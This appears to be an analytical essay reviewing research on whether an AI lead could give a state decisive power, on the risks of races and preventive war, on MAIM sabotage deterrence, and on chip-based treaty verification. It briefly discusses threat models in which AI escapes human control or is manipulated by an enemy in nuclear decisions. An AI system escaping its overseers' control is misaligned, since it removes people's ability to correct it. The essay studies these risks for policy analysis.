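Forethought considers it plausible that the United States could turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. Multiplying the current American share of 25% by eight would give more than 100%, so the comparison works only if it applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. Britain is also a mixed precedent, because other countries later copied its industry and caught up. The United States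 and its allies would have an easier start as a bloc, since they already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, however. Without the Dutch company ASML, for instance, American firms would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced chip-making machines. Forethought considers a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. If the leader's output then doubled every year, it would recover its old level in about 19 months. But the losses might not be equal, and a leader that lost access to chip-making machines could lose the source of its faster growth.

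### How long can others stay behind?

Forethought finds the objection about copying fairly convincing. In the 25% example, the leader's eventual share depends on how long it takes other countries to adopt the same technology and grow just as fast:

| Delay before others also grow at 25% a year | Leader's share once growth rates match |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 33% |
| 5 years | 47% |
| 10 years | 70% |
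| 17 years | 90% |

Delaying copying by two years barely changes the balance between states. To get a dominant share, the leader would have to prevent copying for a decade or more, and its own companies would have reasons to undermine the effort. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there.

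To stop this, the leader would have to block profitable sales, which would make it poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power might do so, as might an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals. Forethought is unsure whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90%.

Even if scarce resources limited growth, the leader in this example could still gain most of the world's output. The example requires its output to grow 44-fold in 17 years, but in the earlier calculation for land and other fixed resources, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output could rise at most 20-fold. The leader would reach that limit after about 13 years, when it would already have 82% of world output. Its growth would then stop, and the others could catch up.

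Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader that claimed energy and materials in space might make a temporary advantage permanent. Even if countries divided these resources in proportion to their output, a state with 90% of total output at the time could keep that share afterwards. Forethought leaves open whether the leader could take a larger share.

The essay also sets aside military intervention, which may be its most important omission. Rivals could use force before the gap became too wide. Even a state with 90% of world output might not be able to control a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy says that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on anything Moscow considers vital. A state with 90% of world output would have an economy only nine times the size of all the others combined.

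Fearon makes the same argument about North Korea, which has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy but can deter an invasion. An economically dominant state would therefore gain political control over nuclear powers only if it also found a way to remove their deterrents, or if they chose to depend on it.

### A research lead that widens

A lead in AI research could help with both growth and weapons, and it might widen by itself. Chan and colleagues calculated a path of software progress on which each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader's software starts out about twice as good as the rival's and is almost 40 times as good seventeen months later, when progress has become ten times faster.

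The rival is still only six months behind, so it will catch up once the leader's progress slows. The leader therefore has to use its lead quickly. Aschenbrenner thinks months might be enough if superhuman hacking could shut down a rival's armed forces, but the rival's nuclear weapons would still be a problem.

A lagging state could close the gap sooner by copying the leader. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model built by copying and improving on American training techniques. Forethought suggests that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing o1 and showing a graph of it performing better when given more computing power to think. One case isn't enough to establish the usual lag, and a four-month lag would matter far more if research were moving ten times faster.

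A rival could catch up even faster through theft. In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage cites experts who found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled state-backed hackers. A rival that stole only a training method would still have to train a model, but one that stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, would have a working system. The analyst Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that China might prefer to let the United States go first, then steal the results and put them to better use.

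Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project counters that diffusion happens at human speed. If stealing a model and getting it running took three months, and the leader was making progress ten times faster than today, the model would by then be two and a half years out of date at today's pace. This is a strong objection to relying on spies to keep rivals level with the leader, but it applies mainly to the theft itself, because a stolen model capable of doing research could start doing it at AI speed as soon as it was running.

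The rival would then need enough chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Chinese AI chips gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, and noted that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If those figures are right, China could make up for much of the disadvantage by spending more money and using more electricity, provided it could make the chips in large numbers. A lead of months therefore looks plausible, while a lead of several years would require much better security and lasting control over the supply of chips.

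### Could AI make the balance steadier?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks uncertainty about a rival's AI is more dangerous than the AI itself. Governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival has or intends. A capable AI could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate and show leaders how their actions would look to an opponent. If rivals tested their plans with compatible models, they might at least agree on which moves were most dangerous.

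Kreps therefore argues that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than spending years when nobody knows who is ahead. She assumes that governments can observe one another's test results and scale of training without revealing their designs. She admits that a state may gain by hiding its progress while others disclose theirs, and that leaders might trust a flawed forecast too much.

Better monitoring would not always be reassuring, either. The same satellites and software could count a rival's missiles, which can calm fears of a secret buildup, and track each missile's location in real time, which an attacker needs to do for a disarming strike.

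## Would fear of falling behind lead to a reckless race or a war?

Governments have to respond to a rival's AI programme before they know what it will produce, so even a mistaken fear can lead to war. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could reassure states that think its AI threatens their survival.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 to the destruction, whoever won. Fighting is worth 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.3 to the weaker one, so both would be better off with any split that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7.

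Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such bargains exist under very broad conditions and found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still miss them. Each side may have private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or the two sides may find a bargain they both like but not trust each other to keep it.

The second problem is worst when power is about to shift. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a state that is weak now but will soon be strong. It can promise to be generous later, but if the shift is large and fast enough, it will certainly want to break that promise. Its rival foresees this and attacks while it is still the stronger of the two.

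For example, suppose the disputed prize yields benefits every year, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before. This year then accounts for 0.1 of the total value and all later years for 0.9. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from next year on. A war would settle the dispute for good.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state.
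2. If it stays at peace, the most the rising state can give it this year is everything, which is worth 0.1.
3. From next year, a war would be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the rising state, so it will never leave its rival more than 0.3. Today that is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.
4. The best possible peace is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37, and the declining state attacks.

Both states would prefer a permanent split of 0.6 and 0.4 over war now, which gives them only 0.5 and 0.3. The declining state refuses that split because nothing will make its rival honour it next year.

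In general, if p is the chance of winning now, q the chance later, c the cost of war to each side and δ (delta) the weight on the future, no peaceful deal is good enough when

p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(q + c)

| Case | Value of war now | Value of the best peace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls from 60% to 20% in one year | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| It falls only to 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| It falls to 20%, but by ten points a year | 0.50 | 0.54 |
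| It falls to 20% in one year, but war costs each side 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

A slower shift helps because the declining state can collect generous payments for four years instead of one. With the fast shift, war stops being worthwhile once each side would lose more than about 0.17 by fighting. The last row is closer to a nuclear war, where even the winner suffers terrible losses.

### How AI could produce such a shift

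If AI progress sped up tenfold, a four-year shift in power could happen in about five months, leaving far less time for payments or negotiation.

The two sides might also disagree about who is ahead, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 0.6 of the prize (0.7 minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting), and no division can give both that much. Rendall and colleagues add that a cyberattack might already have compromised one side's forces without its knowledge.

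A private company's success could also alarm a foreign government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

The United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but Patell and Guest give two reasons why the promise might not reassure them. A penalty large enough to deter a government today might be trivial compared with what it could gain from a decisive advantage. If output grew 30% a year, for instance, a fine equal to 5% of this year's output would equal less than 0.4% of output a decade later. Intentions can also change, because new officials take over or the same officials want more once they have more power.

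Taiwan makes an AI race more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think such a race would raise the chance that a crisis over the island turns into war. Compromise is also harder when the disputed territory is a source of power, since whoever controls the chip plants could use them to demand more later.

But foreign governments probably won't be certain that any of this will happen. Patell and Guest list three things these governments might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy them. If a government thinks each is 80% likely given the one before, the chance of all three is about 51%. Suppose its chance of winning falls to 20%, as in the example, only if all three are true, and otherwise stays at 60%. The best peace is then worth about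 0.55, slightly more than war. War becomes the better choice only if the government puts the chance of that fall above about 64%.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Preventive war is war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, examines three scenarios in which AI might lead to such an attack. They conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely if a state is trying to keep its own monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to stop a rival from getting one.

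Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, quotes the four variables they use:

- how large and fast the expected shift in power is;
- how well an attack would work;
- what it would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway.

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and to give a lasting benefit to whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a lagging state has more reason to think it can catch up.

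A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better means of attack, which may explain why preserving a monopoly is the more dangerous case. The closest precedent is fairly reassuring, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. However, the United States could not have been sure of winning such a war quickly, and a state with superintelligence might believe that it could win quickly.

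Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either superpower would start a war to stop AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not disable a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

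An article in AI Frontiers disputes the idea that governments lack the foresight to act. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it, and both can do so even if their leaders don't believe in superintelligence. This is a good reason to expect spying and plans for sabotage, but it is weak evidence about whether a president would approve a bombing.

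Whether a lagging state would act also depends on how much warning it gets. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, while a sudden algorithmic breakthrough might not. In the power-shift model, a gradual shift is easier to settle peacefully. The danger may therefore be greatest when the shift is too fast for a bargain but slow enough for the other side to see it coming.

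Experts disagree widely about how likely a war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette's work at the low end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons for war to superintelligence and finds a significant risk. It explains how a war could start but does not estimate the likelihood. Because a nuclear war would be so destructive, the lower estimates are more convincing for a deliberate attack, but they apply less well to an unplanned crisis over Taiwan.

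Clark concludes from the RAND work that telling leaders how powerful AI might become helps them prepare, but also gives them the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely.

### Trading safety for speed

A state that fears falling behind is more likely to speed up its own AI programme than to attack its rival's. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how this could affect safety.

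In one model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, and losing is as bad as a disaster. If the second team trails by 0.2, it can cut its safety to zero to catch up. To stay in front, the leader must then keep its safety no higher than its lead of 0.2, which leaves at least an 80% chance of disaster. If losing to a safe rival were only half as bad as a disaster, the second team would have less reason to cut safety, and the leader could raise its safety to 0.4 and still stay in front.

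Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two, which reduces safety. Information can also increase the danger. The table shows the average chance of disaster, assuming that losing is as bad as a disaster and that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
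|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5, because going lower would improve their chance of winning too little to justify the extra risk. When they know their capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, and that lead averages only a third.

This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument, in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, that rivals would be safer if they could observe one another's AI capabilities. Better information could prevent a war that both sides expect to win, but it could also show two close competitors how much safety they must give up to stay in the race.

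The model assumes that safety work always slows developers down, so its percentages are not forecasts. In practice, some safety work would speed a team up, because unreliable AI agents waste research time and can damage a company's systems. The model applies best to precautions that protect everyone else but have little immediate benefit for the developer.

### When would two countries hold back?

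Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the earlier model leaves out the incentives behind countries' investment decisions. In their own model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to develop AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

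If its rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating only when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the value of a better chance of winning. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%, so this value is 2. The table shows one country's payoff when the shared cost is 1 and when it is 3.

| What the countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
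| It accelerates and its rival holds back | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. With a cost of 3, it becomes a coordination game. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but will accelerate if it expects the other to, so both holding back and both accelerating are stable outcomes.

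The race continues in this model partly because the danger reaches its full level as soon as one country accelerates. A country whose rival has accelerated therefore gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might be greater if both accelerated. If the resulting loss were 3 when one country accelerated but 6 when both did, each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.

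They also consider a case in which countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose these returns are worth 1 a round to each country if both hold back and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. With a shared cost of 1, neither country would hold back if doing so had no effect on its rival's later choices. But if each threatens to accelerate permanently should the other accelerate even once, both can hold back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 50%.

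Above 50%, too little time remains for retaliation to hurt, and the reward for reaching AGI first is too close. Cooperation is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still looks distant. It is also easier when being first brings little advantage, acceleration barely improves a country's chances, and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of retaliation works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

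Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding the shared, accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to its model could also create conditions for cooperation. But both papers examine what countries would do given certain beliefs. If one government thinks a catastrophe is likely and the other thinks it is a fantasy, they will judge the benefits of cooperation differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same risks and benefits, and acknowledge this as a limit of their model.

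### Three ways a race could end badly

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers.

The United States could race and still lose, since at most one country can come first. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, if both countries accelerate, each still has a 50% chance of coming first, but both now face the shared cost.

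A race could also cause a war. Besides creating fear of a shift in power, it would hasten the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have given assurances about keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, but a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate them. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. AI could make some decisions more rational, but it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, or an enemy might manipulate it. The political scientist Kenneth Payne suggests that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

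The third danger is that people could lose control of AI. A race leaves less time for alignment research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. It also gives even responsible developers a motive to cut corners. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

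The number of developers also matters, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, although most of those projects probably had little chance of building AGI.

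*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A country would race because it believed the winner could dominate everyone else. But if that is true, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it wins. A system that powerful would also be very dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever did control it might dominate their own country as well.

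This is a strong argument against racing for the sake of domination. It is weaker against a government that expects only a moderate advantage, which could be worth having without giving rivals a reason for war. It also doesn't show that one country should hold back alone. If a rival will build the system anyway, holding back may not reduce the risk of losing control, and may give the rival a better chance of winning.

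### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner used that last point to argue for racing. In 2024, he recommended that the United States build a comfortable lead and then use part of it to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. With a six-month lead, for example, it could pause for four months to make its systems safer and still be two months ahead. It could also use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime.

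The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since its leader can take more safety precautions as its lead grows. But the leader has the full six months only if its rival doesn't respond. If American efforts made China speed up and cut its lag to two months, the same four-month pause would put China ahead. The leader also has to know how big its lead is, which is hard when the other side keeps its best systems secret.

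Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. He also seems to assume that the United States could then either pressure China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also depends on a government that will use its lead to work on safety. They point out that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

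Aschenbrenner's argument supports protecting an existing lead, for instance by making AI models harder to steal, more than it supports going faster. Better security can widen the lead without taking time away from alignment, while an all-out race uses up the time for alignment that was supposed to justify racing.

### Are the United States and China racing?

American politicians and executives talk about AI as a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 President Trump said that whoever wins in AI "wins". Companies behave competitively too. Abraham and colleagues cite Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI.

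The American government's actions have been less consistent. It has loosened its export controls several times and now allows Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. If the government believed that a few months' lead in superintelligence would decide the world's future, it would have little reason to let China buy the chips to catch up.

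The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China does not obviously speak or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be focusing more on using AI widely, while the United States focuses on the most advanced models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was created almost entirely by people associated with the United States.

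Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from government support and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated a foreign threat. In the late 1950s, for instance, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the United States was ahead.

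Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Public statements also reveal little about a secret programme, and a country that expected to copy the leader would have good reason not to announce that it was racing.

The answer also depends on which competition people mean. RAND (2026) divides national competition in AI into five related races, including races to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt AI across the economy. China could be competing hard for military power and economic adoption without trying to win the race to AGI. American officials would overestimate the threat if they treated all of this as a race to superintelligence, but they could also miss real military competition if they noticed only that no race had been declared.

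The available evidence is therefore much stronger for a race among companies, strongly encouraged by Washington, than for a race between two states to build superintelligence. That could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe the American story. In the coordination game, that belief would be enough to start a race even if both countries would rather avoid one.

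## Could deterrence or agreements between states keep the peace?

A government that fears a rival's AI programme can threaten to wreck it, or it can offer to limit its own programme if the rival does the same. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue for the first approach. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. An agreement to limit AI programmes needs a way to detect cheating, and one proposal is to build detection into AI chips.

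### Deterrence by sabotage

Under MAIM, a state's attempt to dominate the others through AI would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think such an attempt would threaten rivals because the state could either use a superintelligence to dictate terms to them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They think fully automated AI research would be the most tempting route to dominance.

Rivals would respond in steps, each more serious than the last:

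1. espionage, to learn what the project is doing;
2. covert sabotage that quietly sets it back;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
4. physical attacks on the data centres;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary, and want states to improve their cyber capabilities to avoid such attacks. They also think the standoff already exists, because a large AI project is easy to damage and hard to protect. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it, and rivals could attack it before it was finished.

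States had to work to keep nuclear deterrence stable, and AI powers would have to do the same with deterrence between them. They could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They could also build data centres far from cities, as nuclear states did with missile silos. And each government should explain in advance what would provoke each step of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war.

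Hendrycks and colleagues pair deterrence with two other policies. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states by tracking chips, guarding model weights and preventing misuse. Competitiveness means strengthening a country's economy and armed forces, for instance by making advanced chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan. This last policy is in tension with deterrence. A new chip industry protects a country from a crisis over Taiwan, but it also adds to the capacity that rivals fear, and they may not be able to tell ordinary ambition from a bid for dominance.

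The paper rejects two alternatives. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and no state could check that the others had stopped. It also argues that a national crash programme to reach superintelligence first would fail because satellites would easily spot it and China would not wait for the result before acting.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

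Several critics think the nuclear comparison is overstated. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned it in 2025. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis asked in *Refining MAIM* what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence. Those conditions are demanding. Rivals must know what is forbidden and be able to see when it happens, the threat must be believable, and carrying it out must do lasting damage.

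A short calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth G to the state that makes it, losing the project costs it L, and s is the chance that sabotage stops the bid. The threat deters only if

s > G/(G + L)

In a nuclear war the loss is enormous, so even a small chance of retaliation deters. A state whose AI project is wrecked loses only money and time. If the prize is worth five times that loss, sabotage must have more than an 83% chance of working to deter a bid. Rivals must notice the bid, recognise that it crosses the line, decide to act and do enough damage. If each of these steps is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance of stopping the bid is only 66%. To reach 83%, each would have to be almost 96% likely. Rivals could reduce the chance of success they need by threatening something more valuable than the project. If the loss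 equalled the prize, just over 50% would be enough. But that means threatening targets outside AI, which could turn a dispute over a data centre into a war.

The first difficulty is detection. A state with satellites can find a large data centre, but the images don't show how fast the research inside is progressing. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence service might steal some of the same data, but it would have to interpret them without help from Anthropic's staff.

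If outsiders can't measure progress well, they can't agree on where the line is either. Research passes gradually from people to AI, with no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. A line at full automation might come too late to act on, and an earlier one would catch harmless projects. Suppose one of 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency classifies each project correctly 90% of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

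Neither side in a nuclear standoff benefits from firing, but a state that is behind in AI benefits whenever the leader's project breaks down, whether or not that project is dangerous. The lagging state therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger. The leader can threaten to retaliate for any sabotage, and if its rivals believe this, their threat of sabotage becomes less credible.

The attacks a government can most believably threaten also tend to do the least lasting damage. Governments already hack one another, so a threat of covert cyberattack is believable, but the target can usually repair the damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and delayed the programme without ending it. Bombing would do more harm, but a government may doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear power over a training run. Even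 a successful bombing may not end a programme. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more resources into a secret weapons programme. If each attack delays an AI project by three months, delaying it by two years would take eight attacks, and the target would learn from each one.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer to the first two problems. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections rather than rely on spies alone. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for military deployments. They also expect the standoff to be temporary, since states that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to become more transparent. Inspections would help a good deal, because a government can see whether a rival has admitted inspectors much more easily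 than it can judge whether the rival is seeking dominance. But relying on inspections makes MAIM depend on verification, and the lack of verification was one of their main objections to a moratorium.

The threat of sabotage could still delay a secret crash programme and make it more expensive, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that it would prevent every attempt.

### What could an agreement check?

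Inspectors could check how many advanced chips exist and where they are, what each data centre contains, and what training runs the chips perform. Chips are the natural place to start because few factories can make the most advanced ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees. A missing batch of chips or an undeclared data centre would then stand out.

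A registry doesn't show what the chips are doing, since the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or train a new model. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing it in a tamper-resistant case. This "guarantee processor" could prove to outsiders certain facts about what the chip has done and will do. For example, if a treaty limited the size of training runs, each chip could certify how much work it had contributed to any one run. Inspectors could add up the certified amounts and compare the total with the registry without seeing the model. A state could then show that it was not preparing a sudden leap ahead.

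Guarantees about the future would be even more useful. A government that grows stronger may want to break its promise to respect the limit, but a chip designed not to exceed the limit would still enforce it, as long as nobody can tamper with the chip. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help states monitor arms control and make binding commitments.

Neither side would trust a chip that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a physical case might be harder to spot than one in an encryption method. They describe several ways to build trust:

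- States could adapt existing security chips. This would be quick, but manufacturers designed them to withstand less determined attackers.
- They could design new components together and make each partner justify every choice, so that a hidden weakness would be hard to slip in.
- Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs.

With two processors, one from each bloc, a country has to trust only its own bloc's processor, and countries outside both blocs are safe unless the blocs collude. Both blocs still have to trust the case, though they could put one bloc's case inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a rise in the cost of such security from, say, 5% to 10% would not make the idea unworkable.

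Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident representatives from each bloc, and random assignment of chips to testing sites and customers. They would also subject a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, to exhaustive tests. If a cheat slips n altered chips into production and inspectors test a share p of the output, the chance of catching at least one is

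1 − (1 − p)^n

| Altered chips | Chance of detection if inspectors test 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detection if inspectors test 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the test detects every altered chip it examines. If it detects only half, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips at the lower testing rate falls from 63% to 39%. Sampling works well against secret large-scale training, which takes a great many chips, but very poorly against theft, because one altered chip may be enough to smuggle out a finished model. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to fill some of the gaps by looking for attempts to evade the system, much as they do with nuclear technology.

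Older chips, which lack guarantee processors, are a further problem. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps doubling every ten months and every new chip has one from tomorrow, older chips will make up half the stock in ten months and about 8% in three years. But unless owners retire them, there will still be as many of them as there are AI chips today, so a treaty would have to account for them separately.

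### What if fewer chips are enough?

Better algorithms could undermine agreements that rely on monitoring chips, because cheaters would need fewer chips to train a dangerous model. Suppose training one takes 100,000 chips today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it will take about 3,700 chips in three years and about 400 in five. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it will take 100 chips in three years and a single chip in five. Inspectors could not monitor every cluster that small.

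The computing power needed may not fall that fast for someone secretly breaking a treaty. Most of the past gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from changes that help more as computing power grows, so a small secret cluster would miss much of the benefit. Developers also find better algorithms by running experiments on many chips, so a treaty that limited experiments would slow the progress that makes cheating easier. Aarne and Petrie accept that any technical threshold will be imperfect, and want treaty members to monitor and renegotiate it.

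A total ban on automated research needs much tighter verification than an agreement to slow it down, because a small hidden cluster matters more when everyone else has stopped. Automated researchers need chips to run on, so a state with a hidden 1% of the world's computing power could run only about 1% of the world's automated researchers. It would be unlikely to overtake rivals who were using the other 99% for the same purpose, but it could take the lead if a treaty stopped them. Letting rivals continue their research would not protect against terrorists, who could do great harm with one dangerous model without overtaking anyone.

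If development spreads to smaller sites, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors. An AI could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was complying, which a human inspector could not do without learning secrets. Both sides would then have to trust the AI inspector, so they would worry about hidden flaws in its software instead of in the chips.

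### Who would control the most advanced AI?

The possible arrangements differ in how much control states would give up:

| Arrangement | Who controls the most capable AI | How others catch cheating |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Each state or its companies | Spying, and inspections that rivals demand under threat |
| Verified limits | Each state, up to a limit | Chip registry, certificates from the chips, inspections |
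| Rules built into chips | Each state, but the chips refuse forbidden work | Tests for tampering, searches for chips without the rules |
| Joint international project | An international body | Any large project outside the body is a violation |

Built-in rules need updates as technology changes, and whoever writes the updates could abuse that power. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers or a supermajority of members to agree, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

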